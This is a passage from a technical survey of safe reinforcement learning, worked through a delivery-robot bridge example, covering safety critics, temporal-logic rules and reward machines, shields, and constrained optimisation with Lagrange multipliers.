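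Zhang and Guo also end training episodes early if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which they set to 0.9. They assume that risk rises linearly to 1 along an unsafe trajectory of $H$ steps and crosses the threshold at step $T$. Avoiding known unsafe states then requires

$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T(1-\gamma^{H-T})}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 10, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 100$ and $T = 90$, $\lambda$ must exceed about 182. The assumption suits a robot that slowly loses its balance. On the bridge, the risk stays at 0.001 until the fall and never comes near the threshold.

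SORL, a method by Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on a safety critic $Q_{\text{safe}}$:

$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda Q_{\text{safe}})\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0,\\ \lambda Q_{\text{safe}}\,r & \text{if } r < 0,\end{cases}$$

and replaces it with $-C$ at a violation. A risky action therefore earns less of any positive reward and suffers more of any negative one. But in safe places, where $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is near 0, negative rewards almost vanish. If the designer charges the robot 1 per step to make it hurry, SORL removes most of that charge wherever the robot is safe, so it has little reason to leave the depot quickly.

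The table shows the weight $\lambda$ at which the robot switches to the road, assuming the crossing takes two moves. Intrinsic fear uses the score of 0.67, and the other two methods use accurate risk estimates without discounting.

| Method | Training reward | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear | $r - \lambda F(s')$ | About 3 |
| Contrastive risk prediction | $r - \lambda\,p(y{=}1\,\vert\,s,a)$ | 995 |
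| SORL | $r$ scaled by $Q_{\text{safe}}$; $-C$ at a violation | About 199 if $C$ is small |

Contrastive risk prediction needs a weight of only 995, half of 1,990, because it penalizes the robot for the same risk at both moves. If the bridge took ten moves to cross and the robot could fall only on the last, the method would penalize it ten times, and the weight needed would drop to 199. The total penalty therefore depends on how long the robot is exposed to a risk as well as how large the risk is.

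Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots, counting a fall as a violation. Over three runs per task, it did about as well as the model-based method of Thomas and colleagues, slightly worse on two robots and better on the other two. Zhang and Guo's method earned much higher returns, with fewer violations, than two methods that adjust the weight of a safety penalty during training.

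Honari and colleagues compared SORL with six methods on seven tasks, including running under a speed limit and turning an egg in a robot hand without crushing it. SORL had higher returns and was safer in two tasks. In three others, it was clearly safer with similar returns, and in the last two it had higher returns with close to the fewest failures. However, they switched off pretraining for every method. One competitor was a version of Recovery RL, and Thananjeyan and colleagues had already found that Recovery RL performs much worse without pretraining. SORL doesn't use the usual safety threshold, but it adds an aggressiveness parameter, which Honari and colleagues tuned separately for each task.

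### Overestimating the risk, and acting on it directly

While a critic is still learning, it may assign a low risk to an action that the agent has never tried. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a term to the critic's training loss that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data, so that untried actions look dangerous. The agent samples up to 100 actions to find one with an acceptable estimated risk, and the policy update also uses the critic's estimate as a weighted penalty.

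Their theorem bounds the failure probability after each update by

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

Here $\chi$ is the chosen limit, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the critic's overestimate, $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change in one update, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the term containing $\epsilon_C$ equals $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, so a change in risk of 0.001 in one state pushes that term above 1. The bound is then useful only if the critic overestimates risk by enough to compensate.

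In five simulated tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Quite a few failures still occurred with the limit set to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early on. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limits.

This caution would do little for the robot once it has crossed the bridge many times, because the method discourages unfamiliar actions and the dangerous crossing is now familiar. If the policy and the recorded trips both always take the bridge, the two parts of the extra term cancel out.

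Recovery RL uses the critic to decide when a separate recovery policy should take over and steer the agent back to safety. In six simulated tasks, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. Several of the competing methods used the same pretrained critic as a penalty, and their results were sensitive to the penalty's weight. On a physical surgical robot, the advantage was about threefold. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy was too weak to prevent the violation.

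### Near-zero violations in recent work

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a critic to block risky options, which are actions that last several steps. The paper reports that a pretrained critic led to almost no violations during training in a simulated driving task. When the critic instead learned during the task, violations were 87% and 83% lower than with the two baselines that reliably solved it.

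*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method with near-zero average costs in all 11 simulated environments. The highest was 0.03, for a one-legged hopping robot. Each environment had 1,500 test episodes, far too few to rule out a rare catastrophe. Even a robot that always took the bridge would have a 22% chance of completing that many trips without a fall.

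### When there is no warning

If the bridge gives way at random, the robot can't tell from what it sees at the edge whether it will fall, so the best a critic can do is predict 0.001 every time. The robot can still use that prediction at the depot to compare the bridge with the road, but an emergency stop on the bridge would not help. Cart Pole with a short fear radius has the same problem, because the agent recognises the danger only when it can no longer escape.

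A longer radius helps only if earlier states contain some sign of danger. Suppose the robot must cross to reach any customer, and the radius extends back to the depot. The fear model then labels the start of every trip as dangerous, so the penalty cannot help the robot choose a safer route.

### When a harmless state looks dangerous

Suppose a second bridge is sound but looks the same to the robot's camera as the weak one. The fear model gives both edges the same score, so the robot takes the road even where crossing the sound bridge would earn 2 more reward.

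The mistake also tends to last. With an ordinary penalty of 10,000, the robot gradually becomes less cautious after a fall as it explores and crosses safely. With intrinsic fear, the danger buffer keeps the old accident, and once the robot prefers the road, few new examples of the edge enter the safe buffer. If 5% of trips in the safe buffer use the bridge, and each road trip passes through one intermediate state, the edge's score rises from 0.67 to about 0.98. The robot is then less likely to forget the danger, but also less likely to discover that the city has repaired the bridge.

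The designer can reduce such mistakes by giving the critic information that distinguishes the two cases, such as the robot's position on a map. In the driving task with options, the agent's state included whether it was school time, and the critic correctly predicted high risk for routes near the school during those hours.

Some labels may also be wrong. In the driving study that spread costs over individual steps, the researchers reversed the safety labels on a random 20% of trips. Violations increased less with their method than with the two baselines, perhaps because spreading the cost averages out some errors. Consistent errors are harder to tolerate than random ones, because an agent maximising its reward can learn to seek out states where the detector misses danger.

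### When there are almost no accidents to learn from

Three in five robots trained on 500 crossings never fall, so their danger buffers are empty and their fear models have no falls to learn from. Giving the fear penalty a larger weight does not help. Shmueli and Shperberg conclude from their example of a missed event that a cost model must recognise a high share of the real violations in the states the policy visits.

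The network can start training after one fall, but half of every batch then consists of copies of the same few states. If it was raining and a red lorry was nearby when the fall happened, the network may learn to treat rain or lorries as signs of danger. *Learning to be Safe* (2020), an early paper on safety critics, identifies queries unlike the training data as an open problem.

Recent methods try to learn more from the few accidents available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience, as intrinsic fear does, so that the critic does not forget old failures as new ones become rare. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes many violations during training to critics that underestimate cost. Its method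 stores past unsafe states and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to similar regions, with a correction to limit the resulting bias.

The designer can also stage accidents before training. Thananjeyan and colleagues steered simulated agents into the nearest obstacle, and nudged a robot arm at random near blocks it could knock over. In the block task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, which dropped sharply with fewer; the main experiments used 20,000. But the critic learns only about the kinds of failure the designer thought to stage. If she records the robot driving off the side of the bridge, the critic may learn to keep it in the middle of the deck, but this won't protect the robot if the deck collapses.

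## Formal specifications that score or block behaviour

A fear model or a safety critic must be trained on examples of accidents before it can detect danger. If the designer already knows when accidents happen, they can write a rule instead. Suppose the delivery robot falls into the river only in high wind. A wind warning is in force on one trip in 100, and on those trips the robot falls on one crossing in ten, so the overall failure probability is still $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$. The bridge is worth 10 in calm weather and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ during a warning, which is still more than the road's 8.

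The designer's rule is "after a wind warning, do not enter the bridge until the all-clear". A robot that obeys it never falls, and earns

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 8 = 9.98$$

per trip. Always crossing earns 9.99, so obedience costs 0.01 per trip, whereas giving up the bridge altogether costs 1.99.

A formal specification is a rule about whole sequences of events, written in a formal language that a machine can check. A designer can use the rule to score an agent's behaviour with rewards or penalties, or to block any action that would break the rule.

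### From a sentence to an automaton

The usual language is linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its formulas start from labels that are true or false at each time step. The robot needs three: "warning", "clear" (the all-clear) and "enter" (the robot moves onto the bridge). The logic combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time. $\mathbf{X}\,a$ means that $a$ holds at the next step, $\mathbf{F}\,a$ that it holds eventually, and $\mathbf{G}\,a$ that it holds at every step from now on. $a\,\mathbf{U}\,b$ means that $b$ happens eventually and $a$ holds until then. The robot's rule is

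$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{warning} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{enter}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{clear})\big),$$

where $\mathbf{W}$ is a weaker "until" that also accepts a run in which the all-clear never comes, as long as the robot stays off the bridge. With $\mathbf{U}$ instead, a robot that sensibly took the road would break the rule whenever the radio failed to announce the all-clear. The choice of label matters too. If the designer used "on the bridge" in place of "enter", a robot already halfway across when a warning arrived would break the rule at once, with no way to avoid it.

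Every violation of this rule happens at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo it. Logicians call such a rule a safety property, and the sequence of events up to the violation a bad prefix. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, represent safety rules by a finite automaton that recognises exactly the bad prefixes. An automaton is a small machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state when it reads a label. The wind rule needs three states. If at most one labelled event happens per step, they change as follows:

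| Current state | After a warning | After the all-clear | After the robot enters the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Warned | Calm | Calm |
| Warned | Warned | Calm | Broken |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The designer then combines the automaton with the environment to form a new problem, called the product. Each of its states is a pair such as (depot, Warned). After every move, a labelling function determines which labels apply to the new situation, and the automaton changes state accordingly. A program can run the automaton alongside the robot and add the automaton's current state to what the robot observes, so it does not have to list all the pairs in advance.

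The extra piece of memory is necessary because the depot looks the same on a calm day as it does ten minutes after a warning. A reward that depends only on position must therefore give allowed and forbidden crossings the same score. If the robot observes only its position, a flat penalty for entering the bridge, like the edge penalty described earlier, either has no effect on the robot's behaviour or keeps it off the bridge in all weather.

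Memory also reduces the penalty the designer needs. With a penalty of $C$ for a fall, a crossing during a warning is worth $9 - 0.1C$, so the robot takes the road on windy days once $C$ exceeds 10. Without memory, $C$ had to exceed 1,990. Falls are as rare as before, but the robot can now identify the trips on which they are common. If the designer instead penalises the move from Warned to Broken, any penalty above 1 is enough, and the robot receives it on every forbidden crossing, whether or not it falls.

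### Rewards attached to the automaton

A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward each time it changes state. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, mainly to describe tasks with several stages. For the wind rule, the machine would output a penalty when it moves from Warned to Broken and zero otherwise.

Because the designer knows the whole automaton, a training algorithm can use each real step to calculate what the reward would have been in every other automaton state. One calm crossing can therefore also teach the robot that the same crossing after a warning would have incurred the penalty. This method, called counterfactual experience, assumes that the automaton state affects only the reward, not what happens in the environment. In the wind example, the weather also makes the robot more likely to fall, so copying the outcome of a calm crossing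 into the Warned state would teach the robot that it always crosses safely in wind.

Some rules describe something the agent must achieve. They are called co-safe if every success becomes final after a finite number of steps, as in "collect the parcel, then reach the customer". *Formal Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Space MDPs via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Lavaei, Somenzi and colleagues, 2020) gives a reward of 1 when the automaton that tracks the rule reaches its accepting state and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward then equals the probability of satisfying the rule. This reward is sparse, so the paper uses the automaton to measure the agent's progress.

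Let $d$ be the smallest number of automaton moves between a state and the accepting state, let $d_0$ be its value at the start, and let $d_{\max}$ be one more than the largest finite distance. States with no route to acceptance also get the distance $d_{\max}$. The potential is

$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \kappa\,\dfrac{d - d_0}{1 - d_{\max}} & \text{if } d > 0,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } d = 0,\end{cases}$$

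and the reward for each step is the change in potential. For the parcel task, $d_0 = 2$ and $d_{\max} = 3$. The start has potential 0, holding the parcel has potential $\kappa/2$, and delivering it has potential 1.

Unlike the potential-based shaping described earlier, this potential does not return to zero when an episode ends, so a robot that fails while holding the parcel keeps $\kappa/2$. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails before collecting the parcel, and another succeeds with probability 0.499 and otherwise fails while holding it. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the first plan scores 0.5 and the second scores $0.499 + 0.501 \times 0.05 = 0.524$, so the robot learns the worse plan.

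Lavaei and colleagues prove that the best policies stay the same if $\kappa$ is smaller than the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best. The bridge and the road differ by only 0.001, so the proof covers them only if $\kappa$ is below 0.001. All the rewards for partial progress then add up to less than a thousandth of the reward for success. A larger $\kappa$ can also work in some cases, but a designer who does not know the success probabilities cannot tell how much larger it can be.

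In the largest test, a simulated BMW had to steer round an accident on a two-lane road 50 metres long while travelling at 16 to 18 metres per second. The agent learned a convincing manoeuvre in fewer than 5,000 episodes with the potential, but had no success in 10,000 episodes without it. The controller was a neural network, so the theorems do not cover this result.

The guarantees apply to tables of values, for which Lavaei and colleagues divide a continuous space into small cells. They bound the resulting error in the probability of satisfying the rule by

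$$\varepsilon = T\,\delta\,\mathcal{H}\,\mathcal{L},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps, $\delta$ the cell size, $\mathcal{H}$ a limit on how sharply the transition probabilities change from place to place, and $\mathcal{L}$ the size of the region the rule covers. Any Q-learner that converges on the cells ends up within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy for the real system. In a traffic-light task, the finest grid gave $\varepsilon = 0.016$. In a room-heating task it gave 0.247, and grids five or more times coarser gave bounds above 1, which carry no information. Even the traffic bound is too loose to tell a failure probability of 0.001 from zero. That would take cells at least 16 times smaller, and many more episodes to fill them.

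### Penalties for breaking a rule

Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, score violations instead of progress. Their safeguard is an automaton that follows the labels of the states the agent visits. Once the automaton enters a group of its own states from which it can no longer accept, the agent receives a penalty $r_N$ in place of the ordinary reward $r_M$.

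According to one theorem, any $r_N$ below $r_M$ makes the best policy as safe as possible. But the proof gives every safe path the same return, $r_M/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't cover tasks in which a riskier route earns more. Those tasks still require calculating a break-even penalty. For example, suppose the rule is "never be in the river", with $r_N = -1$ at every step after a fall and $\gamma = 0.99$. The total penalty for a fall is then about 100, and the expected return from the bridge is about $9.99 - 0.1 = 9.89$. The robot still prefers the bridge to the road, although the road is perfectly safe and both delivery rewards are far above −1.

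The more original part of the method is its curriculum. In a grid world based on Minecraft, the first safeguards forbid all contact with lava and with a monster called a creeper. A later safeguard allows the agent to cross lava after it has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The last safeguard also allows it to meet the creeper once it has gathered wood and iron and visited a smithing table. When the agent first reaches a new automaton state, it starts from value estimates copied from the states that lead there, so it keeps its earlier caution and only has to learn the exceptions.

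Over ten runs, the curriculum led to fewer violations than training with the final safeguard alone, and training with that safeguard alone also left the most rewarding areas unexplored. Ordinary reinforcement learning and intrinsic fear had orders of magnitude more violations. The ranking was similar in a first-person shooting game, where the agent needed a shield before touching lava and both a shield and a weapon before opening a door to an enemy. In that game, a larger $r_N$ also reduced violations during training. The comparison with intrinsic fear is not entirely equal, because the designer specifies what is dangerous for the safeguard, while the fear model has to learn this from accidents.

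### Grading how nearly a rule was broken

A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false, so a robot that passes a centimetre from the edge of the bridge gets the same verdict as one that keeps to the middle. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, applies to measured quantities such as distance and speed. Later work gave its formulas a numerical score called robustness. For the rule "always stay at least 1 metre from the edge", with $x_t$ the distance at time $t$, the robustness of a trip is

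$$\rho = \min_t\,(x_t - 1).$$

The score is positive if the robot kept the rule and negative if it did not. Its size is the margin at the worst moment, which is the minimum over time. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time instead. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.

Such a score gives feedback before anything goes wrong, but it does not fit easily into a return, which adds up rewards over time. Suppose the designer uses the margin as the reward at every step. A three-step trip with distances of 3, 3 and 0.5 metres then has a return of $2 + 2 - 0.5 = 3.5$, while one that stays at 1.2 metres has a return of 0.6, although only the second obeyed the rule. Giving the minimum margin as a single reward at the end of the trip avoids this, but the reward is then sparse again, and the robot must keep track of its smallest margin so far.

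A wide margin also doesn't guarantee a low risk. If the bridge deck can collapse at random, a robot that stays in the middle has the same high robustness on every crossing before the collapse, however likely the collapse is.

### Rules that finite experience cannot settle

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved a limit on learning from rules of this kind. For most formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), no algorithm has a number of samples, fixed in advance, that guarantees a nearly optimal policy whatever the environment's transition probabilities are.

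For example, suppose a robot must keep crossing a river forever without once falling in, and it can use either of two bridges. One bridge never fails, and the other fails once in a billion crossings on average. A robot that keeps using the second bridge will certainly fall eventually, so its probability of satisfying the rule is 0, compared with 1 on the first. A million trial crossings of each bridge would almost certainly look identical. For any number of trials, some failure probability is too small to detect reliably, and a designer who misses it could believe the robot's probability of satisfying the rule is 1 when it is 0, which is the largest possible error.

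The result does not apply to rules whose outcome is decided within a fixed number of steps. If the robot only has to survive 1,000 crossings, choosing the wrong bridge lowers its chance of success by one in a million, which the designer can ignore. The wind rule can be learned for a single delivery with a time limit, but not for a robot that operates indefinitely.

Practical methods therefore build in a time limit. Lavaei and colleagues require the agent to satisfy the rule within $T$ steps. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that if an action's long-run risk exceeds the allowed level, its risk within a finite horizon does too. Thomas and colleagues similarly assumed that an unavoidable crash follows within a fixed number of steps. Damage that builds up slowly, such as a cable wearing a little with each crossing, would need a very long horizon.

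### Blocking an action before it happens

If the specification only scores behaviour, a robot may still break the rule while it learns, and afterwards if the reward is high enough. A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer supplies the specification and a safety abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that contains only what matters for safety.

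An algorithm computes the shield before training starts. It marks every state of the product in which the automaton is in Broken. Then it marks every state where each available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. In every unmarked state, at least one action is certain to avoid the marked states, and the shield permits only such actions. At (depot, Warned), entering the bridge leads to Broken, so the shield blocks the bridge and allows the road. At (depot, Calm), it allows both. The robot obeys the wind rule from its first training episode, without any falls or penalties.

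The calculation includes every possible outcome, regardless of its probability. If the rule were "never be in the river" and the bridge deck could give way at random, the shield would forbid every crossing, even if the deck failed only once in a billion crossings.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow a stated amount of risk. Their method first computes $\beta(s)$, the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ under any policy. It satisfies

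$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\beta(s'),$$

with $\beta = 1$ in unsafe states. The standard way to solve this equation starts from zero and approaches the answer from below, so stopping early would make the world look safer than it is. The researchers therefore compute an upper bound as well and build the shield from that.

The shield gives the agent a risk budget $q$, which becomes part of its state. With each action, the agent also chooses a budget $q'(s')$ for every state it might reach next. The choice must satisfy

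$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,q'(s') \le q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The agent cannot take more risk than its remaining risk budget allows, and it cannot assign a state a lower risk than the minimum achievable from that state. It may also randomise between actions, in which case the budget limits their average risk.

Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.0005 and cannot tell windy trips from calm ones. The river needs a budget of 1, so crossing would use $0.001 \times 1$, twice what the robot has. It can therefore cross on half its trips, for an average reward of $0.5 \times 9.99 + 0.5 \times 8 = 8.995$. If it hears the warnings, it can assign a budget of 0 to calm trips and 0.05 to windy ones, since $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$. A windy crossing uses 0.1, so the robot can cross on all of the calm trips and half of the windy ones. Its average reward rises to 9.985 with the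 same failure probability.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the shielded problem, however badly trained, keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the budget. The guarantee therefore holds both during and after training, although accidents remain possible.

The researchers tested the shield on small simulated tasks. In two of them, an agent had to get past lava while its moves sometimes went astray, and the safety limit was a 1% chance of falling in. In every task, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and learned to reach the goal almost every time. It learned more slowly than an agent without a shield, which headed straight for the goal. Two methods that limit average cost learned to be safe but did not earn the full reward in every task. The largest task, a version of Pac-Man, had more than 100,000 states even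 after the researchers removed the coins from the safety model.

### Blocking without a model

A designer who has no model of the environment needs another way to decide what to block. The safety layer that Gal Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 is meant for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. It learns from random trial movements how each action changes a measured safety signal $c$, using the approximation $c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$. If the policy proposes an action $\mu$ that would push the signal above its limit $C$, the layer substitutes the nearest action that would not. With one limit at stake, the correction has a simple formula:

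$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \mu - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}.$$

If the signal is at 0.8, the limit is 1, $g = 0.5$, and the robot proposes a movement of 1, the predicted signal is 1.3. Then $\lambda = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2$, and the layer reduces the movement to 0.4, which brings the signal exactly to its limit. The method works when danger builds up in a quantity that responds immediately to each action. It predicts only one step ahead, so it may not intervene until a vehicle is already going too fast to stop.

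A person can also block actions. In *Trial without Error*, the source of the Atari catastrophes described earlier, William Saunders and colleagues had a human watch the agent for about four hours and stop any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a classifier to imitate the human's decisions and let it take over. When the catastrophes were easy to recognise, the classifier prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. An agent without blocking kept having catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was more complicated, blocking reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them, partly because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged.

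Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would require an impractical amount of human labour. Rarity increases the labour further. To collect 100 examples of a crossing that should be blocked, someone would have to watch the delivery robot make at least 10,000 trips, since only one in 100 takes place during a warning.

Goodall and Belardinelli let the agent learn its own shield. As in Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL, a backup policy takes over when an action looks too risky. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and follows the backup policy afterwards. The agent takes the action only if this estimate is below the risk allowed for that step. The risks allowed for all the steps add up to no more than the limit for the whole episode.

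The strength of the guarantee depends on how the shield gets its estimate. With a known model it holds from the first episode. If the shield learns a model from experience, the proof requires the agent to try every action in every state on the order of

$$\Big(\frac{H}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\,|S|\,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta}$$

times, where $H$ is the horizon, $\epsilon'$ the precision, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. For a crossing of three steps and a precision of 0.0005, the first factor alone is 36 million. At one fall per 1,000 crossings, a robot that learned on the real river would fall about 36,000 times before this proof applied to its shield. The requirement is a worst case, and counting falls directly takes far fewer crossings, but certifying a small risk by experience always involves taking it many times. A third version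 learns the violation probability without a model, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited experience.

When the dynamics are known, this simpler shield can be easier to train with than the risk budget, even though it cannot always use all the allowed risk. With a limit of 0.0005 and no wind information, the shield would send the robot to the road on every trip, for a reward of 8 instead of 8.995. But Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two methods on four tasks, and the simpler shield earned more on all of them. In a game with coloured zones and bombs, it scored 26.3, against 19.0 for the risk budget. They attribute the difference to the large set of choices that budgeting gives the agent at every step.

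### Shields compared with penalties

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their shield with an unshielded Q-learner that received a fixed penalty for breaking the rule. The table shows results for the model-free shield on four tasks, averaged over the last 100 training episodes of each of ten runs.

| Task | Required probability of safety | Penalty: return | Penalty: safety | Shield: return | Shield: safety |
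|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −22.3 | 0.975 | −21.7 | 0.961 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Bridge crossing, second map | 0.99 | 0.414 | 0.985 | 0.665 | 0.995 |
| Colour World | 0.95 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.996 |

The penalty did as well as the shield on the first bridge and better in Colour World. It fell slightly short of the requirement on the second bridge, where the returns of both methods varied so much between runs that the shield's lead could be chance. The paper concludes that comparable methods cannot reliably stay safe while earning high rewards, but these four rows show only a small advantage for the shield over a penalty of a suitable size. The researchers treated that size as a setting to choose for the task, but a designer with a real bridge cannot try out several values. The table also leaves out early training, when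 a shield with a known model should help most.

Another method in the comparison, which derives its rewards from a temporal-logic formula, did much worse on some tasks. It was safe in only 37% of episodes on the first bridge, the same as a Q-learner that ignored safety, and in 44% of episodes in media streaming.

With neural networks, the contrast was sharper in the Atari game Seaquest but less favourable to the shield in three simulated navigation tasks. In Seaquest, the agent had to return to the surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton for this rule needs about 30 states because it has to count the steps. An agent trained without the rule scored 2,440 and broke it at a rate of 17.9 per 10,000. With a penalty whose weight was adjusted automatically during training, the rate fell to 1.9 but the score fell to 580. With the learned shield, the rate was 2.5 and the score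 was 2,700. In the navigation tasks, the shield led to fewer violations than the adjusted penalty but also lower scores. In one of them, driving a car-like robot to a series of goals, the agent had a violation rate of 0.004 and a score of 7.6 with the shield, compared with 0.044 and 11.2 with the penalty.

### Whether agents come to depend on the block

A robot trained with a shield may still head for the bridge once the block is gone, like the robot that a supervisor turned back at the depot. What it learns depends on how the training algorithm treats a blocked action. Suppose the robot proposes the bridge during a warning and the shield sends it by the road, where it earns 8. Recovery RL records the result under the action that the agent proposed, so the robot values "bridge" at 8, the same as "road". If the designer later removes the shield and the robot breaks the tie at random, it will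 cross on half of the windy trips, with a failure probability of $0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0005$.

If the algorithm instead records only the action the robot carried out, the estimate for the bridge during a warning stays at its initial value. But if a neural network produces the estimate, it may drift towards the 10 that the robot earns on calm days, and the robot will then propose the bridge every time.

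Goodall and Belardinelli give each rejected action a value of zero. The road's value of 8 is higher, so the robot learns to choose it without the shield's help. They note that an agent can otherwise get stuck proposing rewarding but unsafe actions, especially if the shield wrongly allowed some of them early in training. Their proof requires non-negative rewards. If the robot received a reward of −1 for every step and no other reward, zero would be the highest value available, and the robot would learn to propose the actions that the shield rejects.

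In a 2022 ablation study, Nathaniel Hamilton and colleagues tested whether agents come to depend on run-time assurance, the aerospace term for a monitor that takes over from a controller when safety is at stake. They trained agents with and without several such monitors. Agents sometimes came to depend on the monitor, more often with training methods that learn only from the current policy's own experience. A designer who plans to remove the monitor should therefore test the agent without it in simulation first, and one who plans to keep it has to make sure that it cannot fail. The study also found that a well-designed reward generally mattered more for training than safe exploration.

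### What the guarantees assume

A shield can enforce only the rule it is given. If ice caused a fifth of the robot's falls and wind caused the rest, a robot that always obeyed the wind rule would still have a failure probability of 0.0002. The rule also forbids only entering the bridge, so a robot already on it when a warning arrives can stay there through the storm without breaking the rule.

The automaton must also receive the right labels. Omi and colleagues allow uncertain labels, as when a car recognises a pedestrian with some probability, but their automaton still moves according to the label the agent observes. When the robot's radio misses a warning, the automaton stays in Calm and the shield allows the crossing. If the radio misses one warning in 20, the failure probability is $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 0.1$, or one in 20,000, but the shield's records show no violations.

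A probabilistic shield is only as accurate as its model of the danger. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the safety dynamics is a strong assumption, though most work on shielding makes it. The robot that cannot hear warnings crosses on half its trips to keep its failure probability within a limit of 0.0005. If the bridge really fails twice in 1,000 crossings, that probability is 0.001, double the limit. A designer can guard against this by assuming a higher risk than she expects, but the robot then earns less reward. If she assumes that the bridge fails once in 100 crossings, the shield allows the robot to cross on only 5% of its trips, and its average reward drops from 8.995 to about 8.10.

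## Constraints on average cost and on the worst outcomes

To set a penalty, the designer must decide how many deliveries would offset one fall. She may find it easier to limit how often the robot falls, for example to at most once in 10,000 trips. In constrained optimisation, she specifies this limit, and the training algorithm searches for a penalty that keeps the robot within it.

### The constrained problem

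A constrained MDP is a Markov decision process with a second signal, the cost, and a limit $d$ on its expected total. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected cost, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The robot's cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, so $J_C$ is its failure probability, and $d = 0.0001$. A robot that takes the bridge on a fraction $b$ of its trips has a cost of $0.001b$ and earns $8 + 1.99b$. It should therefore use the bridge as often as the limit allows, which is on 10% of trips, for an average reward of

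$$0.1 \times 9.99 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8.199.$$

Most algorithms solve the problem through its Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the agent faces an ordinary problem with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each fall. The right multiplier for the robot is 1,990, the break-even penalty. The bridge and the road are then both worth 8, and adding $\lambda d = 0.199$ gives 8.199, the value of the constrained problem. With the right multiplier, this sum always equals the constrained value in a constrained MDP of this kind if some policy stays strictly below the limit, as the road does here. This requirement is called Slater's condition.

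At a multiplier of 1,990, however, every mixture of bridge and road scores the same, so the penalty alone gives the robot no reason to choose 10%.

### Rounds of multiplier updates

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. In each round, the agent improves its policy for the current $\lambda$, the algorithm measures the policy's cost, and the multiplier moves in proportion to the violation:

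$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}.$$

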